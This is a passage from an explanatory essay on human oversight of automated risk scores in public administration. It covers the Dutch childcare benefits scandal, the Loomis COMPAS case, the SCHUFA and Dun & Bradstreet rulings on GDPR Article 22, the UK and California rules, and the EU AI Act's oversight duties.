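Green describes a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" and said that face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies, not the detective, had decided that the police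 would use it.

Blame can also shift from the reviewer to the tool. The bail judges Albright studied had some protection when they followed a lenient recommendation, because they could blame the tool. Whether blame falls on the reviewer or the tool, the people who chose the tool may escape scrutiny. Green notes that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by saying it was only a second opinion that staff would review.

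### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them.

From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. High-scoring applications went to an employee for a manual check, but the employee received no information about why the score was high.

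Unlike DWP's reviewers, who do not know that a model picked the file, the Dutch employees knew that the model had flagged a file but not why. They could not ignore the score or test it, and an employee who saw one file at a time could not tell that the model was treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

The model was only one of the ways parents came under suspicion. Investigators also suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their customers, with no individual evidence against many of them. However a parent came under suspicion, a strict reading of the law then turned small gaps in paperwork into huge debts. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs had to return the entire year's benefit.

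Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent owes the other €1,000 but has proof of paying only €900. A proportional rule would accept €10,900 of the €11,000 and reclaim about €91. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the authority reclaimed the full €10,000. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan, and some lost their homes.

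Many people could have stopped this sooner:

- The caseworkers could request and read documents, but they worked under the all-or-nothing rule and did not write it.
- In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had wronged the parents in one large investigation and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside.
- The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that year, and the authority did not pay it at the time.
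- The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it accepted proportional repayment.
- Ministers and members of parliament had written the law and pressed for a hard line on fraud.

Palmen's memo matters most for deciding who was responsible, because after it senior officials could no longer claim they did not know about the wrong done in that investigation. Unlike a caseworker, they had the power to change how the authority treated every parent in the group.

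*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the authority. The Dutch data protection regulator, which had found the authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, fined it €2.75 million in 2021, though the money stayed within the state.

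Compensation has been slow. In December 2020, the government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials eventually recognised more than half of them as victims. In 2025, many of those parents were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000.

### Repairing the review

The EDPS thinks reviewers can do much better with the right support. It recommends that organisations give them enough time for each case, train them with examples of the system's failures, and assign a second reviewer to critical decisions. A second reviewer who does not know what the first decided is less likely to be swayed by the first reviewer's mistake.

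Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefit office could borrow this technique by mixing old claims whose true status it has already established into reviewers' caseloads. Reviewers would get the feedback that many of them lack, and the office could calculate their hit and false alarm rates.

When a review fails, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to look for the causes in workload, procedures and design before blaming the operator. It uses Robodebt as an example of staff having intentions unsuited to oversight, because targets rewarded them for the number of debt notices they issued.

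These measures would have helped some Dutch parents. A caseworker with more time might have phoned to ask for a missing receipt. But if €100 really was missing, the caseworker would still have followed the rule correctly by demanding €10,000, and a second reviewer would have agreed. The EDPS acknowledges that oversight cannot fully fix an inherently flawed system, and also asks for institutional review before deployment.

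### Proof before use

Green would move the main safeguard to that earlier stage. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed the reviewer's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely. He found little evidence that people could do what any of the policies expected. He also argues that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about bad tools and shifting responsibility from the leaders who adopt a tool to the staff who operate it.

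His alternative, institutional oversight, has two stages. In the first, the agency justifies its plan in writing. Some uses are prohibited no matter how accurate the tool is. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far tests show that the tool is accurate and fair.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
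| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the tool helps | People only |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the tool helps |

If people and the tool will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool, followed by monitoring after launch. The economist Johannes Walter has likewise called for randomised trials of human oversight, and for the law to rely on oversight only where it works. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

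The Dutch authority would have struggled to pass the first stage because it would have had to disclose that nationality was an input and test whether staff who were given no explanation for a flag could tell when it was false. Palmen's memo suggests that some officials would have objected if anyone had asked for their reasons in public.

The second stage is a less certain protection. Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action against fraud in 2013, so an elected body might have approved the model. Evidence also takes time to gather, and an analysis of nearly 1,900 bail cases in Dane County could not establish whether the PSA improved judges' decisions. A strict burden of proof would therefore keep out some useful tools along with the harmful ones. That loss is easier to accept for a tool that can cost a family a year's benefit than for one that delays a payment by a day.

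### Control over which tools enter

Courts can also act as gatekeepers, as the case of Eric Loomis shows. In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted him of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited his scores from COMPAS, a risk scoring program, when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the developer's trade secrets prevented him from checking how the software produced the scores.

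The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as they used their discretion, saw a list of warnings about the tool and did not let the score determine the sentence. The court noted that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

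Under the gatekeeping argument, a court or agency has to settle a tool's quality before anyone uses it in an individual case. If the tool predicts better than people do and spreads its errors fairly, officials should follow its prediction and resist adjusting it by instinct. If it predicts worse, they should not use it, because a judge cannot repair a bad prediction by giving it a little less weight.

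The state should impose a burden such as prison only on people who had a fair chance to avoid it by choosing differently. A score that predicts what a person will do should therefore rest only on that person's own past actions, and only on actions they could have known might count against them. COMPAS assessments do not meet this standard because they can draw on family background and friends' behaviour.

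This test would have excluded the Dutch model, since nationality is not something an applicant did. But it would also exclude the parts of the PSA that use age, which many courts accept as a factor and which helps predict new arrests. A court that applied the test strictly would give up some accuracy for fairness.

A tool can beat reviewers on average and still be wrong in a case where a reviewer knows a decisive fact, such as what a payslip shows or that someone has a broken leg. The better bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study outperformed the algorithm by using information it lacked. Weak tools should be kept out of use, but screening them out is a poor reason to stop reviewing the scores of the tools that are adopted.

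### Predictions that nobody should use

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base decisions about that person on the prediction. The paper argues that such a system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids a recurring set of flaws.

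"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven criticisms of tools that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The target may be a poor proxy, the training data may not match the people whom the tool scores, and social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Technical adjustments cannot remove unequal results between groups. People can change their behaviour to suit the score. Finally, giving everyone a real chance to contest the decision takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the tool.

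In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, and conclude that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". This claim is stronger than an objection about values because it concerns the accuracy, efficiency and fairness that developers promise. It is also harder to defend for every use, since some of the seven problems apply much less to the PSA's simple points or a benefit office's check for wrong payments than to a forecast of a child's life. Developers and campaigners can use a 27-question rubric to see which problems a given system has.

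The main reply is that people make bad predictions too. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai compare human judgement to an algorithm with its own flaws, including fatigue, prejudice and poor memory. People often cannot explain their decisions accurately either. An agency should therefore compare a tool with the officials it would replace or advise. The evidence from Harris County supports this argument, because two magistrates there agreed on bail only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

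The Dutch case partly supports removing the risk model. Doing so would have ended one form of discrimination, but investigators would still have cut off benefits to every customer of a suspect childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to do when nobody has compared decisions made with and without the score. Wang and colleagues would stop the tool until its developer justifies it, while Coglianese and Lai see no reason to presume that officials do better. The comparison is often missing because courts do not learn how detained defendants would have behaved, and offices rarely recheck the claims they refuse. A caseworker cannot collect that evidence from a single file, but the organisation can by auditing a random sample of both kinds of decision. It should therefore answer for the errors that such an audit would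 have exposed.

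## Legal rights to human involvement in a decision

If an organisation never runs the audit that would expose its errors, a claimant it has wrongly refused has to seek a correction herself. European data protection law can give her some rights that help, including a right to have a person review the decision. Whether she has these rights usually depends on how much a person was involved in making the decision.

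### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, which covers any automated prediction of how a person will behave, so it includes risk scores.

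An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- An EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can state their view of the case, contest the decision, and demand that an employee intervene. If it relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards. Benefit offices usually act under legislation, so a claimant may have to check that legislation to find out what she can ask for. Police forces and prosecutors come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

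An office cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. Uber was also fined €825 million over Article 22 decisions, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

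A person therefore keeps their Article 22 rights when a reviewer merely confirms a score, but has only whatever appeal other laws provide when a reviewer really decides. Losing those rights is harder to justify if real review does not reliably correct errors, and the Michigan agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part. European investigators with the same record might still pass the test for meaningful involvement, because it covers their authority, competence and attention and does not require an office to show that their review makes decisions more accurate.

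### A proposed change that is not yet law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new version would be worded as a permission, allowing an organisation to base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only in the same three situations as before.

The Commission also wanted to settle a dispute over whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract when a person could make it instead. A bank employee, for example, could assess a loan application. The Commission's wording would still allow software to make the decision, so lenders could rely on the contract exception much more easily.

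EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first draft from the EU's member states left the change out, which EDRi welcomed in March in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A May draft published by the Council of the EU (2026) brought back part of the rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets the loss of the clarification about contracts, which survived only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but does not bind like an article.

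None of this has become law, and as of December 2026 the original Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament did not yet have one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The two sides cannot start negotiating a final text until Parliament agrees its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

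### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what their score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights of the inputs secret. It also argued that it did not make decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

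The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which would know, would have no duty to explain. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply with it even if nobody complains. Barczentewicz thinks the Council's return to the old wording preserves this reading.

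If a bank employee looks at each low score and clicks "refuse", the score still falls under Article 22, so the credit agency needs one of the three exceptions and has to provide the safeguards that go with it. If the employee instead asks for payslips, considers them and sometimes lends to people with low scores, the agency has a better argument that the bank does not draw strongly on its score.

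The court did not say what override rate would meet the test. Staff at Polish job centres changed fewer than 1% of profiles, and a score followed that closely would probably meet it. A bail tool probably would not if judges rejected half of its recommendations to detain. Cases in between are harder to decide, because an override rate does not show whether employees examined the evidence.

In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it. The hypothetical benefit office does both, so a claimant there would not need the judgment to find out who owes her an explanation. She would still have to show that the office's reviewers played no meaningful part in refusing her claim.

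### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the organisation must explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month. An automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had indicated that the customer might not be able to pay. The customer wanted to know why, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

People can ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds on them. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the court ruled that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The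 judges suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

For the shift worker in the earlier example, such an explanation might be: "Your reported income varied by €900 between months. If it had varied by less than €400, the software would not have flagged your claim." She has information about her shifts that the software lacks. She would learn from this explanation that her shifts matter, which she probably would not learn from a page of coefficients.

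The court also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had given as its reason for withholding its weights. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

If a reviewer only confirmed a score, the office cannot answer a request for an explanation by saying that an employee checked the file. It has to explain how the software used the claimant's data, which the reviewer may be unable to do. The Dutch tax authority's caseworkers, for example, could not have told a parent that her nationality had raised her score.

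The duty to explain a score is clear only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If a caseworker had made a real assessment of the parent's file, the authority could have argued that it did not have to explain the score, even though the caseworker opened the file because of it.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions on nearly any legal ground in data protection law, including its own legitimate interests. Restrictions close to the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

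An employer can therefore reject job applicants automatically without asking for their consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. But Article 22C requires every organisation that makes such decisions to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These four safeguards also apply when a public body acts under legislation, so a UK benefit claimant can rely on Article 22C instead of looking for them in another law.

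Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further, but Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU court issued it after the UK left the EU.

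The details are therefore largely a matter for the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 under the title *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A chapter of the draft, ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), sets out three questions:

1. Is a system making a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect?
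3. Is the decision solely automated, with no meaningful human involvement?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the organisation must provide the safeguards. The ICO wants organisations to consider the questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores them all, and a manager reads the top 50 applications and chooses one applicant. The software rejects the other 950 without anyone reading their applications, so the manager's review does not help them. If the employer regards the appointment as the only decision, it can still say that a person made it.

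In a similar example in the draft, an insurer's software analyses drivers' social media posts, turns the results into a risk score and bases the premium on it. Producing the score is profiling, and setting the premium from it without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. The rules can apply to simple software, so they could cover a points table as well as a machine-learning model.

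The ICO's earlier guidance on AI describes the reviewer's role more fully. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation, not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside other factors. DWP can reasonably claim to meet this standard when it declines a flagged advance, because the employee assesses the request without seeing the risk rating.

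In June 2026, the ICO was still consulting on the draft guidance, so the tests in it may change. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will draw on the guidance.

### California's right to opt out

California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

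The business has to tell people before it uses the technology on them. They can then opt out, or ask afterwards how the system worked and what result it produced for them. In many cases, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. That person has to consider any information the applicant sends, so the applicant can supply missing context.

The rules define human involvement more exactly than either the GDPR or the UK Act does:

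| | Starting point | Enough human involvement to avoid the rules | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Authority, competence and a look at all relevant data, according to the regulators' guidelines | Human intervention, a chance to state their view, a way to contest, an explanation |
| UK | Allowed with safeguards, except for some uses of sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest |
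| California | Allowed after notice | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | An opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal; an explanation |

An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which is close to the EU court's "draws strongly" standard. The agency dropped this provision in 2025. A bank in California can therefore stay outside the rules by having an employee analyse each score along with the rest of the file, even if the employee almost always agrees with the score.

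The rules also apply only to businesses, so they do not help people scored by a court or benefit office. Much credit data is exempt because US federal law already covers it. That law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the main reasons and disclose any credit score it used. A rejected loan applicant may therefore learn more about their score than a defendant who is denied bail.

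### Loomis and the right to accurate information

Eric Loomis could not see how COMPAS produced the scores that the judge cited at his sentencing. He had no statute like the GDPR to rely on, so he argued that the judge had violated his constitutional right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced based on accurate information.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that Loomis could check the inputs to his risk scores. The court reasoned that they came from his own answers to a questionnaire and from public records of his crimes, so he could point out mistakes and argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the inputs would have helped him challenge a mistake such as an extra conviction on his record, but not show that the formula gave too much weight to a correct answer or left out something important about him.

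The court relied on the judge to make up for this. The written warnings it required tell judges that:

- the developer's trade secrets prevent disclosure of how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised concerns that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
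- the corrections department developed its use of the tool for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing

The warnings are accurate and useful, but a judge who reads that scores describe groups still does not know whether the defendant's score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

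When Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin, the developer's trade secrets kept him from seeing how his risk score was calculated. If he had instead been refused a phone contract in Vienna because of an automated score, the developer would at least have had to show the details to an authority or a judge, who could have ordered it to share them with him.

### A South African appeal that excluded new evidence

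South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income. It has paid R370 a month since April 2024, and applicants qualify only if their income is below R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks millions of applications against other government databases and looks at the money entering applicants' bank accounts. Like Robodebt, the system applies fixed rules and can leave out context.

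Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her R700 to pay for their mother's medicine. The bank check shows a R700 deposit, which is above the limit, so SASSA refuses her grant for that month. The figure is correct, but the money was not income in the ordinary sense.

She could appeal to an independent tribunal, but the rules barred new evidence on appeal, so she could not have sent in the pharmacy receipt. Even a conscientious tribunal member who saw only the records SASSA had used would have had no new reason to doubt the result.

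The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules under the constitutional right to social assistance. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour, finding several parts of the system unconstitutional, including the requirement to apply online, the wide definition of income and the limits on appeals. The government then sought leave to appeal. Under South African law, this normally suspends a court's order, so the ruling did not by itself give refused applicants a better hearing.

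The two organisations challenged whole rules rather than a single refusal, which is unusual in cases of this kind. They could show the court how the same check affected people across the country, whereas an applicant who contested the R700 in her own case would at best have recovered a month's grant.

### Who can use these rights

Claimants cannot contest a score they do not know about. The ICO warns that profiling is "often invisible to people", and that people in precarious financial situations or with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. Many of the people benefit offices score belong to one of these groups.

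Besides knowing that a score exists, the claimant has to learn what raised it, recognise which fact it left out, and find evidence of that fact. Suppose that 60% of the 700 people whom the invented office wrongly refused discover that software flagged them. If half of those people receive an explanation they can use, and half of that smaller group can document what was missing, 105 people can argue their case. Not all of them will appeal, which is one more reason appeals reveal so few errors.

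Requests for personal data are one of the few ways to find out about a score, and Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. The Digital Omnibus could make this harder. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This might include a driver who wants evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's May draft is narrower because it would require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights (reported in Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*).

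Even if she gets a good explanation, the shift worker has to work out for herself that the office needs her rota. If the refusal letter says only that the office could not verify her circumstances, she has no reason to send the rota.

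## What organisations must do to make oversight work

The benefit office could ask every flagged claimant about their working hours, so that the shift worker doesn't have to guess. It will only do this if somebody there knows what the form leaves out and staff have time to ask. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties of this kind on the organisations that build and use AI systems, and those duties apply whether or not anyone complains.

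Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including scoring people for public benefits, loans and jobs, and several uses in policing and the courts. The Act calls whoever develops a system or places it on the market the provider, and whoever uses it the deployer, so an office that builds its own tool is both.

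A risk score in the high-risk class stays there when an organisation adds a human reviewer. The Act's rules on oversight expressly mention systems that only provide information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat human involvement the same way. Simple software is more likely to fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS carried out rules that people had written, so the Act probably would not cover them.

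### Where the law stands in December 2026

None of the duties below applies to risk scores yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, which include most risk scores, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The proposed changes to data protection law are separate and still under negotiation.

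Most of the technical standards are unfinished. They matter because the Act sets only general goals for oversight, and a standard can turn these into requirements that an engineer or inspector can check. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The quality management standard EN 18286 reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It helps providers organise and document their work, but following it does not show that a caseworker can recognise a false flag. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, took comments on it until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

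The guidelines on classification are also a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 to help organisations and regulators judge which systems are high-risk (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a practical guide to human oversight, but it is not legally binding.

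### Article 14: five abilities

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, such as a screen that shows the inputs, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The system must let its overseers do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these five things, listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, to the benefit office.

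| Ability under Article 14(4) | In the benefit office | Errors it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A caseworker knows that the form omits shifts and notices when flags suddenly double | Missing context, if the provider discloses the gap; a changed world, if it alters the scores |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a flag may sway her | None directly, though she may look harder for all kinds |
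| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She reads a 30% score as three in ten, and not as a finding of fraud | Chance: she expects many false flags but cannot tell which they are |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | She clears a flag after seeing a rota or payslip | Missing context and wrong input data that she has already found |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | A manager halts scoring after the law on benefits changes | A changed world or a wrong target that somebody has already found |

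Most of the list concerns what a person can do once they know of an error. Only the first ability directly concerns finding errors, and monitoring for anomalies would not reveal the shift workers' problem because their scores do not look unusual. The caseworker would gain more from a sentence in the instructions saying that the tool has no information about when people work.

A wrong target is even harder to deal with. If the developers never noticed that their records count late paperwork as a wrong payment, they cannot warn anyone about it, and nobody would have a reason to use the stop function, even if it worked perfectly.

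Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. In the face recognition experiment described earlier, volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would accept about 4% (0.21 × 0.21). The real figure would probably be higher, because a pair of lookalikes that fools one person is likely to fool another.

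EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for a benefit refusal, however much the family stands to lose.

### Aware of the bias, but still biased

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether that is enough. A caseworker could pass a quiz on automation bias and still uphold every flag, and her employer's training records would not show it.

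Making people aware that a tool could lead them to discriminate may not prevent harm. European recruiters and bankers were as likely to follow a discriminatory tool as a fair one, even when researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The duty is also hard to enforce. If a caseworker upholds a false flag, a regulator cannot tell from the file whether she was unaware of the bias, knew about it and gave in to it, or made a reasonable judgement on poor evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act puts the awareness duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A provider cannot, for example, stop an office from giving its staff only four minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards draw on current research about how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers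 be responsible for the result.

In the Act's defence, no provider could meet a duty to guarantee that a caseworker will be free of bias. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A court could read that word as requiring evidence that oversight works, although the sentence covers only what the system's design makes possible.

### Article 26: the office's own duties

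Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Ben, the caseworker whose supervisor blocked him from clearing a flag, lacked authority, and Anna lacked the support she needed to contact the claimant. An office that fixed both problems would catch more errors caused by missing context or wrong input data, since a phone call or a payslip can reveal either.

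However, the same article lets deployers organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. An office with competent but overworked reviewers could argue that it complies, and a regulator would have to show that "necessary support" includes time.

Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These checks could catch changes in circumstances, for instance when a new group of people starts to claim a benefit and the old data no longer resemble the new claims. They are less useful against data-entry mistakes. If a clerk enters a weekly wage as a monthly one, the data are relevant but wrong, so the claimant would need to rely on the separate duty in data protection law to keep personal data accurate.

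The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This is a strong duty because it applies before any court or regulator has ruled. The duty could limit the damage when a system has the wrong target, lacks context or operates in conditions that have changed.

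An office has to find a problem before it has a reason to suspend the tool, and a manager who counts only successful appeals might see no reason to stop. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require random audits, so whether an office runs them depends largely on whether the provider's instructions include them.

Logs could help the office find problems later by letting analysts match old scores to outcomes. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for many risk scores. RisCanvi predicts reoffending over five years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would lose its record of the scores long before it could check them. Michigan's review reached back almost four years. For tools like these, the retention period has to be based on the system's purpose rather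 than the six-month minimum.

Two duties apply even if a person makes the final decision. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers that use a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. These provisions would partly fill a gap in data protection law, which gives a clear right to an explanation of a score only if no person was meaningfully involved.

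### Article 27: an assessment before first use

Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that scores job applicants normally has no such duty, although its system is also high-risk.

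The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including arrangements for complaints.

Among the Act's duties on deployers, this assessment is the most likely to catch missing context before it harms anyone. An official who has to list the people a tool might harm may well think of those whose income varies from month to month, such as shift workers. Describing the tool's purpose alongside its target could also expose a mismatch, as with late paperwork. The deployer must update the assessment when something in it changes, which helps when the world changes. The assessment cannot predict chance errors, but it can reduce the harm they do, for example by having the office keep paying people while staff check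 a flag.

The part about oversight is the weak point because the deployer has to describe its measures but does not have to show that they work. For example, a deployer could truthfully write that "a trained caseworker will review every flagged claim" even if its caseworkers cleared flags at random.

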